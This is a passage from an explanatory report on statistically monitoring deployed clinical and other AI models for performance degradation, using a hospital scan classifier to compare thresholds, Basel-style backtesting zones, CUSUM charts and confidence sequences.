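The corrected estimate is therefore 9%, give or take 3.7 points (5.3% to 12.7%). Strictly, the formula treats the checked and graded scans as separate sets, but using only the 900 unchecked scans for the grader's share gives the same margin. The experts' 100 checks alone would give an estimate of 8%, give or take 5.3 points, so adding the grader's results narrows the margin by about 30% without any more expert time. This range is good evidence that the site is no longer at 5%, but it does not establish that the site has passed 8%. With only three differences, the formula is a rough approximation, and Angelopoulos and colleagues offer more cautious intervals for small samples.

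The benefit depends on whether the grader and the experts mark the same scans as wrong. Suppose only 2 of the 5 scans the grader marked as wrong are among the 8 the experts marked. They now differ on nine scans, three that only the grader marked and six that only the experts did. The corrected estimate is still 9%, but its margin grows to 6.0 points, which is worse than using the experts alone. A regulator therefore needs both sets of verdicts case by case, because the totals of 5 and 8 are the same for the useful grader and the useless one.

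More checks narrow the margin. After four weeks with the same rates at one site, it would be 1.8 points. Pooling one week across all 40 sites would reduce it to 0.6 points, but would hide a single bad site in the average. These margins apply to one estimate made at a time fixed in advance. A hospital that reviews the estimate every week and acts on the first bad result needs wider margins.

The method can also correct a confidence-based estimate, since the grader can be as simple as the rule "count every scan below 0.62 as an error". For the new scanner, that rule estimated an error rate of 5% when the true rate was 12%. Among 100 random scans, the rule would mark about 5 as wrong and the experts would find about 12. Adding the difference of seven percentage points brings the estimate to about 12%. The margin of error might be no narrower than with expert checks alone, because low scores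 do not reliably identify which scans are wrong on that machine.

### What random selection buys

Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, assumes that the checked cases and the rest come from the same distribution. Choosing the checked cases at random from the current week's cases ensures this, so the hospital does not have to know whether the drift is covariate shift, label shift or something else. A random sample of 100 scans would contain about 5 errors in World A and about 11 in World B, although no label-free method could tell those worlds apart. If a medical guideline has changed, the experts apply the new one, and the estimate reflects the change.

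If the scans that experts check aren't chosen at random, the correction can be wrong. Suppose the grader overlooks errors only among scans that the classifier marked "normal", and a site sends its experts only "suspicious" scans. The grader and the experts will agree on every scan they compare, so the correction will be zero and the estimate will stay at 6%, even if the true rate is 9%. Checking 1,000 suspicious scans instead of 100 would make the site more confident in this estimate without making it more accurate.

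Random selection can give some scans a higher chance than others. A site may want to check suspicious scans more often, since errors are more common among them. It can do so if every scan has some chance of selection, the site records that chance, and the calculation gives more weight to scans that were less likely to be chosen. Scans with no chance of selection leave a gap in the error estimate, as refused loans do.

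Random checks are more expensive for the loans themselves, because no expert can tell from a refused application whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank would have to lend to a random few of the applicants its model rejects and accept the losses. The equivalent for patients with a high predicted risk of death would be to withhold treatment at random, which no hospital could justify. The best available substitute there is expert opinion about what would have happened without treatment.

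Even for scans, the corrected estimate is only as accurate as the experts' verdicts. If the classifier labels a scan normal and the tumour is too faint for the experts to see, they will confirm the label, and the estimate will leave out the error until the patient returns with symptoms.

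## Setting the threshold

To use an error estimate as a trigger, designers must decide which value should raise an alarm. This means choosing what to compare the estimate with, how much worsening to accept, how many cases to count before judging, and which groups of patients to judge separately. They must make these choices before monitoring starts, because once results come in, everyone involved will know which choices favor them.

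### The baseline

The error rate at approval, 5% in the hospital example, can serve as the baseline for every site without further measurement, but it can cause needless alarms at sites where the normal rate is higher and still acceptable. A hospital with unusual patients might have run at 7% since its first day, which is within the regulator's tolerance. If the alarm goes off at 10 or more errors among 100 checked cases, it will go off about every six weeks at this hospital.

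Tests before sale can also fail to predict what happens in use. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes seven AI products that the British regulator examined with their makers. One of them, TORTUS, writes notes from medical consultations. Its guardrail against manipulation by users significantly reduced out-of-scope output in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the system.

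A local trial period gives a baseline from real use. The site might check 100 cases a week for its first four weeks and take the result as its normal rate. But with only 400 checks, a site whose true rate is 5% can easily measure anything from 3% to 7%. Any fault present from the start also becomes part of the baseline. If the trial gives 7% and the tolerance is three points, nobody intervenes until the site reaches 10%. A regulator can limit this by keeping 8% as a ceiling for every site, whatever its baseline.

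Alternatively, the regulator can compare the system with the people who would otherwise do the work, as in the London mammography trial, which tied its limit to the first human reader's recall rate. In the MHRA's discussions, some experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee this themselves. This comparison matters most when the response is to switch the system off. If radiologists working alone would misread 9% of scans, switching off a classifier that misreads 8% makes patients worse off.

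Human readers are a poor baseline for a system that outperforms them. Octopath, another product in the sandbox, found 32% more dividing cells in tissue slides than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that a high proportion of its detections were real. A trigger that counted every disagreement with a pathologist as an error would penalise the system for correct detections.

The provider holds the approval data and the hospital holds the local data, so each could argue for the baseline that suits it. The regulator is the natural party to choose the baseline.

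### How much worsening to accept

A tolerance of three points means accepting up to 30 additional wrong answers a week at each site. Statistics can't determine how many are acceptable. The MHRA found across its sandbox that a statistically detectable change is not the same as a clinically important one, and concluded that thresholds should rest on clinical relevance as well as statistical reasoning.

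The two can diverge in either direction. As the discussion of trend reporting noted, a network-wide error rate of 5.8% would be statistically significant but well within tolerance. Conversely, a rare-disease clinic with 20 checked cases a month can miss a large increase in its error rate. If it raises an alarm at four errors, it will detect a doubling from 5% to 10% in only 13% of months.

One sandbox product, Eye2Gene, deals with inherited eye diseases and faces this second problem. Patients are few, outcomes take a long time, and genetic tests are often inconclusive, so even the checked cases may lack a definite correct answer. Octopath, which had a different problem, found about 91% of the cases it should have, but that figure varied noticeably from week to week, apparently because the mix of patients changed. A threshold on the weekly figure could therefore trigger an alarm when only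 the patient mix had changed.

The MHRA's evidence consists of workshop discussions and manufacturers' case studies, and several products were included only in simulations. It includes no trial in which clinically chosen thresholds led to better decisions than statistical ones. The distinction is still sound, as the arithmetic above shows.

Clinical relevance also depends on the kind of error. Participants in the sandbox proposed combining the frequency of errors with their severity. The hospital regulator could set one limit for all errors and a stricter one for missed tumours, but severe errors are usually rarer, so changes in their rate are harder to detect. Suppose the classifier normally misses a tumour in 2% of cases, and five or more misses in a week's 100 checks trigger an alarm. A site with no change has a 5% chance of an alarm that week, and a site where the rate has doubled to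 4% has a 37% chance.

The MHRA recommends that manufacturers justify their thresholds and agree them early with Approved Bodies, the organisations that assess higher-risk devices before sale in Great Britain. That works for technical details, but there is a good case for the regulator to set the tolerance itself publicly, with advice from clinicians and patients, because it determines how many patients get wrong answers before anyone acts.

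### One site in one week

Once the regulator has chosen 5% as the baseline and 8% as the level for intervention, it still needs a cut-off for the number of errors among the 100 checked cases. If the site's true error rate is $p$, and the experts choose cases at random, the chance of finding $c$ or more errors is

$$P(X\ge c)=\sum_{k=c}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

With $c=10$, a site that is still at 5% has a 2.8% chance of an alarm in a given week. A site at 8% has a 28% chance, so the alarm misses a real failure in nearly three weeks out of four. Other cut-offs exchange one mistake for the other:

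| Alarm at | Chance of an alarm at a 5% site | Chance of an alarm at an 8% site |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors | 12.8% | 55% |
| 9 or more | 6.3% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 2.8% | 28% |
| 12 or more | 0.4% | 10% |

These chances apply to a single test, so a network that tests 40 sites every week will have more alarms of both kinds. A site can improve them only by checking more cases. The next table shows results for different sample sizes, with the chance of a false alarm kept near 3%.

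| Cases checked | Alarm at | Chance at a 5% site | Chance at an 8% site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 errors (10%) | 2.8% | 28% |
| 400 | 29 errors (7.25%) | 3.1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 64 errors (6.4%) | 2.9% | 98% |

With 100 checks, the alarm has to be set at 10%, above the 8% that the regulator cares about. With 1,000 checks, it can be set below 8% and still cause few false alarms. A legal requirement to "act when the measured error rate reaches 8%" would therefore mean something different at each sample size.

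A site can reach 400 checks by quadrupling its experts' time or by pooling four weeks of results. Pooling requires no extra expert time but takes longer. A site with an 8% error rate produces 120 additional errors in four weeks. If its decline began halfway through that window, the experts would find about 26 errors among the 400 cases, which is below the cut-off. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency among the questions that practitioners have not settled.

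The regulator could leave the choice of window to the provider and the hospitals and require only that the test meet two conditions, for example a false-alarm chance of at most 3% per test and at least a 70% chance of detecting an 8% site within four weeks. The provider and the hospitals could then find the cheapest way to meet both.

For any window, the threshold has to be set using samples of the same size as those used in operation. If a hospital applied the 7.25% threshold for 400 cases to 100 cases, it would raise an alarm at 8 errors, with a false-alarm chance of 12.8% instead of 3.1%. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, encountered a more extreme version of this mistake when they simulated a monitor for AI agents at financial firms. A common calibration method that did not match the test used in operation flagged about 90% of the sound agents in the highest risk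 tier. Matching the calibration to the operational test removed the problem. They simulated only 17 agents, but the error is easy to make with any signal.

### Subgroups

A system can perform acceptably on average and still work badly for a group of patients. DeepX, which makes a skin-cancer triage tool, raised this problem in the MHRA sandbox, where it examined how to monitor performance across skin tones.

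In the hospital example, suppose a tenth of patients have metal implants and the classifier's error rate for them rises from 5% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 6.5%, well short of 8%. A single site checks about 10 such patients a week and would expect to find two errors a week instead of one every two weeks, which is too small a difference to act on. Across all 40 sites, however, experts check about 400 of these patients a week and would find about 80 errors instead of 20.

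The practical approach is to test each site across all its patients and each subgroup across all sites. This still misses a subgroup for which the system performs badly at only one site. A hospital that suspects such a problem has to check more cases from that group.

Clinicians are best placed to suggest the subgroups because they know where the images or the disease differ. The regulator should fix the list in advance and keep it short, because each additional test adds false alarms. The thresholds also have to stay in force during repairs, because improving results for one group may make them worse for another. One question in the DeepX workshop was how to avoid this.

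### Weighing a missed failure against a needless audit

The cut-off of 10 errors is so far only a convention. A regulator can derive one from the cost of a needless audit and the cost of missing a failing site. Suppose, using invented figures, that 38 of the 40 sites have an error rate of 5% this week and two have a rate of 8%. A needless audit costs £9,000. Each additional wrong answer costs £1,200 on average in late treatment and unnecessary tests. A failing site that goes unnoticed until next week's check produces 30 additional errors, which cost £36,000.

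| Alarm at | Needless audits expected | Failing sites missed | Expected cost of both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors | 4.9 | 0.9 | £76,000 |
| 9 or more | 2.4 | 1.2 | £64,000 |
| 10 or more | 1.1 | 1.4 | £62,000 |
| 11 or more | 0.4 | 1.6 | £63,000 |
| 12 or more | 0.2 | 1.8 | £66,000 |

Ten is the cheapest cut-off, though not by much. The same result follows from a general rule. An audit is worth its cost at a site with $x$ errors if

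$$\left(\frac{0.08}{0.05}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.92}{0.95}\right)^{100-x}>\frac{38}{2}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless audit}}{\text{cost of a missed failure}}$$

The left side is how many times as likely $x$ errors are at an 8% site as at a 5% site. It is 3.7 for nine errors and 6.1 for ten. The right side is $19\times\tfrac{1}{4}=4.75$, so audits should start at ten errors. If a missed failure were 20 times as bad as a needless audit, audits should start at seven. If the two were equally bad, audits should start at 13, but the checks would then hardly ever find a failing site.

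Even a site with exactly ten errors has only about a 24% chance of being one of the two failing sites. The audit is still worthwhile because its burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

The calculation has weaknesses. Nobody knows beforehand how many sites are failing, real error rates are not limited to 5% and 8%, and people will disagree about how much weight to give a late cancer diagnosis. But a regulator who picks a cut-off without doing the calculation still implicitly weighs audits against missed failures. Writing down the figures lets critics identify which ones they dispute. The company should not set the figures alone, because it may pay for the audits while patients bear most of the harm from a missed failure.

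### The Basel backtesting rule

Bank supervisors have used a trigger based on a model's own errors since the late 1990s. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) is its original text. (The Committee is an international body that writes standards for banks.)

Every day, a bank's model forecasts a trading loss that the next day's actual loss should exceed only 1% of the time. Supervisors call a day with a larger loss an exception. Each quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should have two or three. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

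The bank multiplies its forecast loss by a set factor to find how much capital it must hold against trading losses, and exceptions raise that factor. The starting factor was 3 in 1996. The Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach* applies a starting factor of 1.50 to a different measure of risk and calls the yellow zone amber, but the zone boundaries are the same. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* reprints the 1996 error probabilities.

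| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Addition to the factor of 3 (1996) | Factor today | Chance that an accurate model reaches this number | Chance that a model wrong on 2% of days stays below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | None | 1.50 | n/a | n/a |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% | 86.9% |
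| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 93.4% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% |

About 11% of accurate models reach the yellow zone by chance, while 44% of models that fail at twice the intended rate stay in the green zone. The Committee used zones because it concluded that no single cutoff for the number of exceptions would keep both errors rare.

The penalty is meant to roughly restore the model's intended 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's forecast covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the forecast loss would have to be about 1.14 times as large to cover 99%, and raising the factor from 3 to 3.40 is an increase of roughly that size. The Committee also considered extreme losses when it chose the steps, because they are more common in markets than a normal distribution implies.

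Under the 1996 text, the supervisor raises the factor in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The Committee writes that it has "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". The bank must document and explain every exception, and the appropriate response depends on whether the cause was a coding error, a crude model, an unexpected market movement or chance. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic, and today the supervisor may instead forbid the bank to use the model.

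Two details of the current rule would suit a trigger for AI. First, a day counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce the forecast or the result. Under the same principle, a hospital would count a scan as an error if experts were supposed to check it but didn't. Second, the rule also tests individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital by a standard formula instead of its own model. A desk also has to switch if it has more than 30 exceptions in a less strict test, which uses a forecast that should fail on 2.5% of days.

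### The exceptions of March 2020

The market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was the rule's hardest test. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) used confidential data that US banks gave their supervisors. Nine of the largest banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each, which was enough to move a typical bank from the green zone to the yellow zone within weeks. Without intervention, the higher factors would have raised capital requirements by a total of 3.3 billion dollars.

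To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran several standard forecasting models on a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best of them had six exceptions in the same quarter, and the worst had 11. The banks' models did about as well as the best of these, even though the banks' portfolios were much more complicated. This is good evidence that the markets were the main cause, although banks have an incentive to forecast losses cautiously, which may have made their models look more accurate than they were.

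US regulators first let banks keep their end-2019 factor through 30 September 2020. After reviewing what caused the exceptions, they excluded all those from 6 to 27 March 2020. Exceptions outside those dates still counted because most came from month-end adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

Other authorities achieved a similar result in different ways. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) allowed banks to offset the increase by reducing another capital requirement. The European Central Bank lowered a different part of the multiplier, according to Mondaq's *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk*. An amendment to EU law, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020), let supervisors disregard exceptions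 from 2020 and 2021 in individual cases if the model was not deficient.

The supervisors reasoned that the rule would have made things worse, because banks would have needed more capital just as they were losing money and might have cut their lending. The error probabilities also hold only if each day's result is independent of the others, but the exceptions of March 2020 largely had one common cause. The 1996 text allowed for a different response even to ten exceptions after a sudden change in the markets, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

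Designers of AI triggers can expect similar events. One software update from a scanner manufacturer could cause alarms at all 40 hospitals in the same week. It would help to write down beforehand who may set an alarm aside, on what evidence and for how long. The benchmark comparison is worth copying too. If independent readers also make more mistakes on that week's scans, the scans have probably become harder.

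That finding might spare the company a penalty, but the review should still go ahead because a missed tumour harms the patient whatever the cause. The backtesting penalty exists to correct poor models, so supervisors could reasonably waive it when the models were not to blame.

### Where the analogy with banks fails

A bank learns the right answer for every forecast by the next day, while the hospitals learn it only for the tenth of their cases that experts check. Where answers come late or never, as with card fraud and refused loans, a trigger has to rely on an estimate, whose errors add to the chance variation that the Basel probabilities describe.

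The bank's forecast is also supposed, by definition, to fail on 1% of days, so its baseline needs no measurement, whereas the classifier's 5% is an estimate. If it came from 1,000 test scans, the true rate at approval could easily have been anywhere between 3.7% and 6.4%. A site with a true rate of 6% would reach ten errors in 7.8% of weeks, instead of the 2.8% expected at 5%, without any change in the classifier.

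Finally, a bank can compensate for a weak model by holding more capital, and supervisors can adjust the amount in small steps. The closest equivalent for a hospital that uses AI to read scans is to have people reread a larger share of them. There may be no equivalent for an AI agent that takes irreversible actions.

### Separating a review from a suspension

A regulator could follow the Basel zones and set a low threshold for a mild response and a high one for a severe response. The yellow zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. For the red zone, that chance is at least 99.99%. With 100 checks at a hospital site where the expected error rate is 5%, the yellow zone would start at nine errors and the red zone at 15.

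The cost calculation gives nearly the same answer. If a needless suspension costs ten times as much as a needless audit, the right side of the inequality rises from 4.75 to 47.5, and suspension becomes worthwhile at 15 errors. A site with a 5% error rate would reach that number in about one week out of 7,000, but a site with an 8% error rate would reach it in only 1.3% of weeks. The high threshold therefore protects patients mainly against large increases in the error rate. A site whose rate had tripled to 15% would reach the threshold in slightly more than half of all weeks.

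To detect a smaller decline, a second sample works better than a higher error threshold. When experts find ten or more errors in the first 100 cases, the site opens a review and checks 400 new cases, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes per scan. It suspends the classifier if 29 or more of those are wrong. Under both tests, a site with a 5% error rate has less than a 0.1% chance of suspension from any one week's check, and a site with an 8% error rate has a 20% chance. The second sample must consist of new cases because the high error count in the first 100 triggered the review. A regulator can combine this review at 10 errors with an immediate return to human readers at 15.

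Narayanan and Nagaraj also use a two-stage response in their design for AI agents, so that one unusual reading does not lead to an irreversible action. In the MHRA sandbox, red, amber and green ratings controlled updates to a tool that summarises hospital records for patients' discharge. A planned change could not go ahead if it failed its acceptance checks. The MHRA suggests that manufacturers specify in advance which measurements, at which thresholds, will allow, pause or end a planned change.

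These thresholds are for changing a product, and a regulator would have to add its own for suspending one. That threshold should depend on what replaces the system. If the hospital's radiologists have a 4% error rate and enough time to read the scans, suspending the classifier when its error rate is 8% prevents 40 errors a week. If they are so short of time that scans would wait for weeks, the regulator may prefer to keep the classifier running and have people reread the scans most likely to be wrong.

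## Keeping false alarms under control

A sound site, meaning one still at 5% error, has a 2.8% chance of reaching ten errors among its 100 checks in any one week. That looks safe until the site repeats the test every week for a year:

$$1-(1-0.028)^{52}=0.77$$

The site has a 77% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. Forty sites with no real fault together raise about 59 false alarms a year, or 1.1 a week.

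Most alarms are false even when a site is failing, because sound sites far outnumber failing ones. If one of the 40 sites has degraded to 8% error, then in an average week the 39 sound sites raise 1.10 false alarms and the degraded site raises 0.28 true ones. The share of alarms that are true is $0.28/(0.28+1.10)$, or about one in five.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a simulation to show that repeated checks raise the chance of a mistake. They drew yes-or-no results whose true average never changed and computed an ordinary lower confidence limit, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. When they computed it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, it was wrong in about 10% of runs. When they recomputed it as results came in, the share of runs with at least one mistake soon passed 10%.

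The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the network at 5% a year limits each of the 2,080 weekly tests to a 0.0024% chance. That raises the cut-off from ten errors to 17. A site at 8% error reaches 17 in about one week out of 415, so the regulator would wait eight years on average to detect it. The delay is so long because each test uses only one week's data.

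### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence in a running score. Each error raises the score, each right answer lowers it a little, and it never falls below zero. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which concerns the monitoring of surgeons, gives the update after case $i$ as

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+W_i)$$

$$W_i=\begin{cases}\ln(\theta_1/\theta_0) & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\ \ln\dfrac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0} & \text{if it is right}\end{cases}$$

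Here $\theta_0$ is the acceptable error rate and $\theta_1$ is the rate the chart should detect. If these are 5% and 8%, an error adds 0.470 and a right answer subtracts 0.032. An error counts nearly 15 times as much, so a hospital can use whole numbers, adding 15 for an error, subtracting 1 for a right answer, and raising an alarm at, say, 200.

A week with $x$ errors in 100 checks then changes the score by $16x-100$, apart from small differences when the score touches zero during the week. Suppose a site starts at zero and has six mediocre weeks:

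| Week | Errors in 100 checks | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +28 | 28 |
| 2 | 9 | +44 | 72 |
| 3 | 7 | +12 | 84 |
| 4 | 9 | +44 | 128 |
| 5 | 8 | +28 | 156 |
| 6 | 9 | +44 | 200 |

No week reaches ten errors, so the weekly cut-off never raises an alarm, but the chart raises one in week six. If there had been only three errors in week three, the score would have dropped from 72 to 20.

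The next table compares this chart with two weekly cut-offs. It assumes that checks are independent and that the hospital updates the score after every checked scan.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms at one site | False alarms a year at 40 sites | Average wait at 8% error | Average wait at 12% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in a week | 35 weeks | 59 | 3.6 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 13 errors in a week | 683 weeks | 3 | 18 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
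| CUSUM, alarm at 200 | 605 weeks | 3 | 6.3 weeks | 2.1 weeks |

The chart and the cut-off of 13 have similar false-alarm rates, but the chart detects an 8% site almost three times as fast. It has little advantage when a failure is large and sudden. Compared with the original cut-off of ten, the chart reduces false alarms from 59 a year to three but takes nearly three weeks longer to detect an 8% site, which makes about 80 additional errors in that time. If one site has degraded, about seven in ten alarms raised up to its detection will be true.

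A CUSUM chart guarantees an average time between false alarms. Any such chart will eventually raise one, and a site where nothing is wrong has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in a year with this chart.

The designer also has to choose how large a change the chart should detect. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, set up charts to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would score poorly on a standard health check. By comparison, a rise from 5% to 8% is a 65% rise in the odds. A chart tuned to a smaller change takes longer to accumulate evidence.

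Case numbers also affect how long it takes to reach an alarm, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses how much they differ between hospitals. A site that checks 50 scans a week instead of 100 needs the same number of scans to reach an alarm, so the time doubles from 6.3 weeks to 12.6.

The score can't change until someone knows whether the answer was right. *CGR-CUSUM* compares charts on implant failures. A chart that recorded only whether an implant had failed within one year lagged a year behind charts that used each failure as it occurred. However, the faster charts missed two hospitals that the slower one detected.

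A more basic drawback of this chart is that a site's score can drift upwards even when the site is within the regulator's tolerance. A site at a steady 7% is within the permitted three points, but its score reaches 200 after about 12 weeks on average. The hospital could build the chart around 8% and 12% instead, but the chart would then react slowly to a site at 9%.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size, fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The hospital can therefore look after each scan, stop whenever it likes, and still rely on the result. For a lower limit $L_t$ on the true error rate $R$, the guarantee is

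$$P(\text{there is any } t\ge1 \text{ with } R<L_t)\le\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a mistake over the whole life of the monitor.

One way to build such a sequence is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that a site's error rate is above 5%. Her money is multiplied by 1.6 at every error and by 0.968 at every right answer. If the true rate is 5%, these are fair odds, since $0.05\times1.6+0.95\times0.968\approx1$. Ville's inequality shows that, at fair odds, her chance of reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however long she plays. Reaching £20 therefore gives the hospital good evidence that the error rate is above 5%. In the six weeks above, she would pass £20 in week four.

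The analyst builds a confidence sequence by running a bet like this against every possible error rate and discarding the rates against which the gambler has reached £20. The remaining rates form the interval.

The logarithm of the gambler's money is the CUSUM score without the rule that stops it from falling below zero. Because of this rule, good weeks don't build up a deficit in the CUSUM, so it reacts quickly to a late decline but will eventually raise a false alarm. Without the rule, the gambler has a less than 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but a good year leaves her with almost no money, and she would need many bad weeks to win it back.

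### A test that ignores benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to raise an alarm only when a model's error has risen by more than a set tolerance.

1. From labelled cases at approval, compute an upper limit $U_S$ on the original error rate.
2. After each new labelled case, or each batch, compute a lower limit $L_t$ on the error rate in use.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t>U_S+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

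If the shift is benign, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two limits. The proof requires that the cases be independent and that each case's loss have an upper bound, which it always does when answers are scored as right or wrong. The error rate can change in any way from one case to the next.

The upper limit in step 1 makes the test cautious. If the hospital classifier's 5% came from 1,000 scans, $U_S$ is about 6.4%, so with a tolerance of three points, the lower limit must exceed 9.4% to trigger an alarm. A site at a steady 9% would almost never trigger one, however many scans the experts checked. An approval test with 10,000 scans would lower the threshold to about 8.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, such as 8%, which removes the problem.

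With a fixed limit, the test still needs many labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* gives an approximate formula for the delay. If the lifetime chance of a false alarm is 5% and the site is bad from the first day, the formula gives about 490 checks (five weeks) for a site at 12% and about 1,540 (15 weeks) for a site at 10%. Both figures assume the analyst has tuned the test to the true rate, which nobody knows in advance. In return for the delay, a site can stay at 7% for years with little risk of an alarm.

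A failure that begins late is harder to detect because the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If a site runs at 5% for a year and then jumps to 12%, that average takes another 39 weeks to reach 8%, and allowing for chance adds more time. This is the test's most serious weakness for a regulator, which would mostly be monitoring systems that worked well at first.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to fix this by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms, as with a CUSUM. If the hospital starts a new test each week and gives each a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm, false alarms at a site will be at least 100 weeks apart on average. Across 40 sites, that could still mean a false alarm every two or three weeks.

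Their experiments support the claim about benign shifts. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, set the tolerance at ten points, and fed it distorted digits in batches of 50, repeating each setting 50 times. Clean images did not set off the alarm. The only consistently harmful distortion moved and skewed the digits, although it looks like the mildest to a human eye. On colour photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused an alarm. A well-known alternative, which looks for any departure from a stable stream of data, behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful.

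### Fewer labels, or none

The 2026 extension keeps the test but adds an automatic grader, using prediction-powered inference to correct it with a few expert labels. At each step, the method receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The grader's quality affects the speed of detection but not the false-alarm guarantee.

In one experiment, a small language model answered exam questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error since the start passed the tolerance at step 280. The test raised its alarm at about step 530 with labels alone, at step 509 with the weakest grader added, and at step 450 with the strongest. In an image experiment, the average error passed the tolerance at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800 with labels alone. Since each step uses one label, a hospital that checks 100 scans a week would get the alarm between a few days and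 a week earlier. A weak grader can slow detection, because combining its verdicts with the experts' widens the range of possible estimates, which the test has to allow for.

False alarms in the language-model task stayed below the 15% target throughout. But the experiments' default setting allowed a 25% lifetime chance of a false alarm. If 40 hospitals used that setting, ten whose systems were working properly might eventually raise a false alarm.

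In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) remove the need for labels during monitoring. They train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case. Using labelled cases, they choose a cut-off on this prediction that separates high errors from low ones with few mistakes. During monitoring, they use a confidence sequence to track the share of cases above the cut-off. The second model need not predict errors accurately, as long as it ranks most high-error cases above most low-error ones.

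The guarantee depends on the assumption that mistaken flags do not become more common. Suppose that at approval the second model flags 100 of 1,000 scans, 40 of them real errors and 60 correct answers. Patients whose scans are unfamiliar but easy to read then arrive, and the model flags 150, still with 40 real errors. The monitor subtracts the original 60 mistaken flags and estimates 90 errors, so it may raise an alarm even though the number of real errors has not changed. COVID-19 patients in the Ontario X-ray data could have had this effect. Amoukou and colleagues say that the assumption does not always hold exactly, but that violations were small in realistic tests.

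In tests on about 7,300 artificial shifts across four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. On US census data, with models trained in one state in 2014 and used in other states and later years, the shift began at case 3,300 and the average alarm came at case 3,727. Only 2% of alarms were false, but the method missed 52% of the harmful shifts. These tests counted any increase in error as harmful, so they do not measure how well the method would distinguish a 7% error rate from a 9% one. The method's low false-alarm rate makes it useful for deciding where to send experts, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a site is sound.

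### The case for making valid monitoring standard

Dolin and colleagues argue that all predictive clinical AI should have "statistically valid" monitoring, by which they mean methods with explicit error rates, assumptions stated beforehand, and reproducible results. They object to the current practice of occasional manual checks, which leaves regulators unable to tell how often the checks would miss a failure.

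They propose treating each monitoring question as a hypothesis test. One test checks whether performance has dropped by more than a set margin since approval, which is the three-point tolerance in the hospital example. Another checks whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum, which is the 8% limit.

Rival approaches have drawbacks. A model that keeps learning in use can adapt immediately, but it needs frequent labels, and its constant changes make it hard to tell which version caused a problem. Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability that something has changed, but it depends on prior estimates that clinics rarely have. Methods based on conformal prediction assume that the order of cases carries no information, which is doubtful when hospitals, seasons and treatments differ.

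It makes sense to require stated error rates, because a regulator can't compare two monitors without them. But the rates hold only if the assumptions behind them do, and three of those assumptions could easily fail in a hospital.

The basic design compares one period before deployment with one after. A hospital that repeats the comparison each week again faces the 77% chance of a false alarm, unless it uses a sequential method. Dolin and colleagues mention such methods for large deployments and recommend checking the data sequentially to reduce the number of labels needed, but the tests they describe in detail are for a single comparison.

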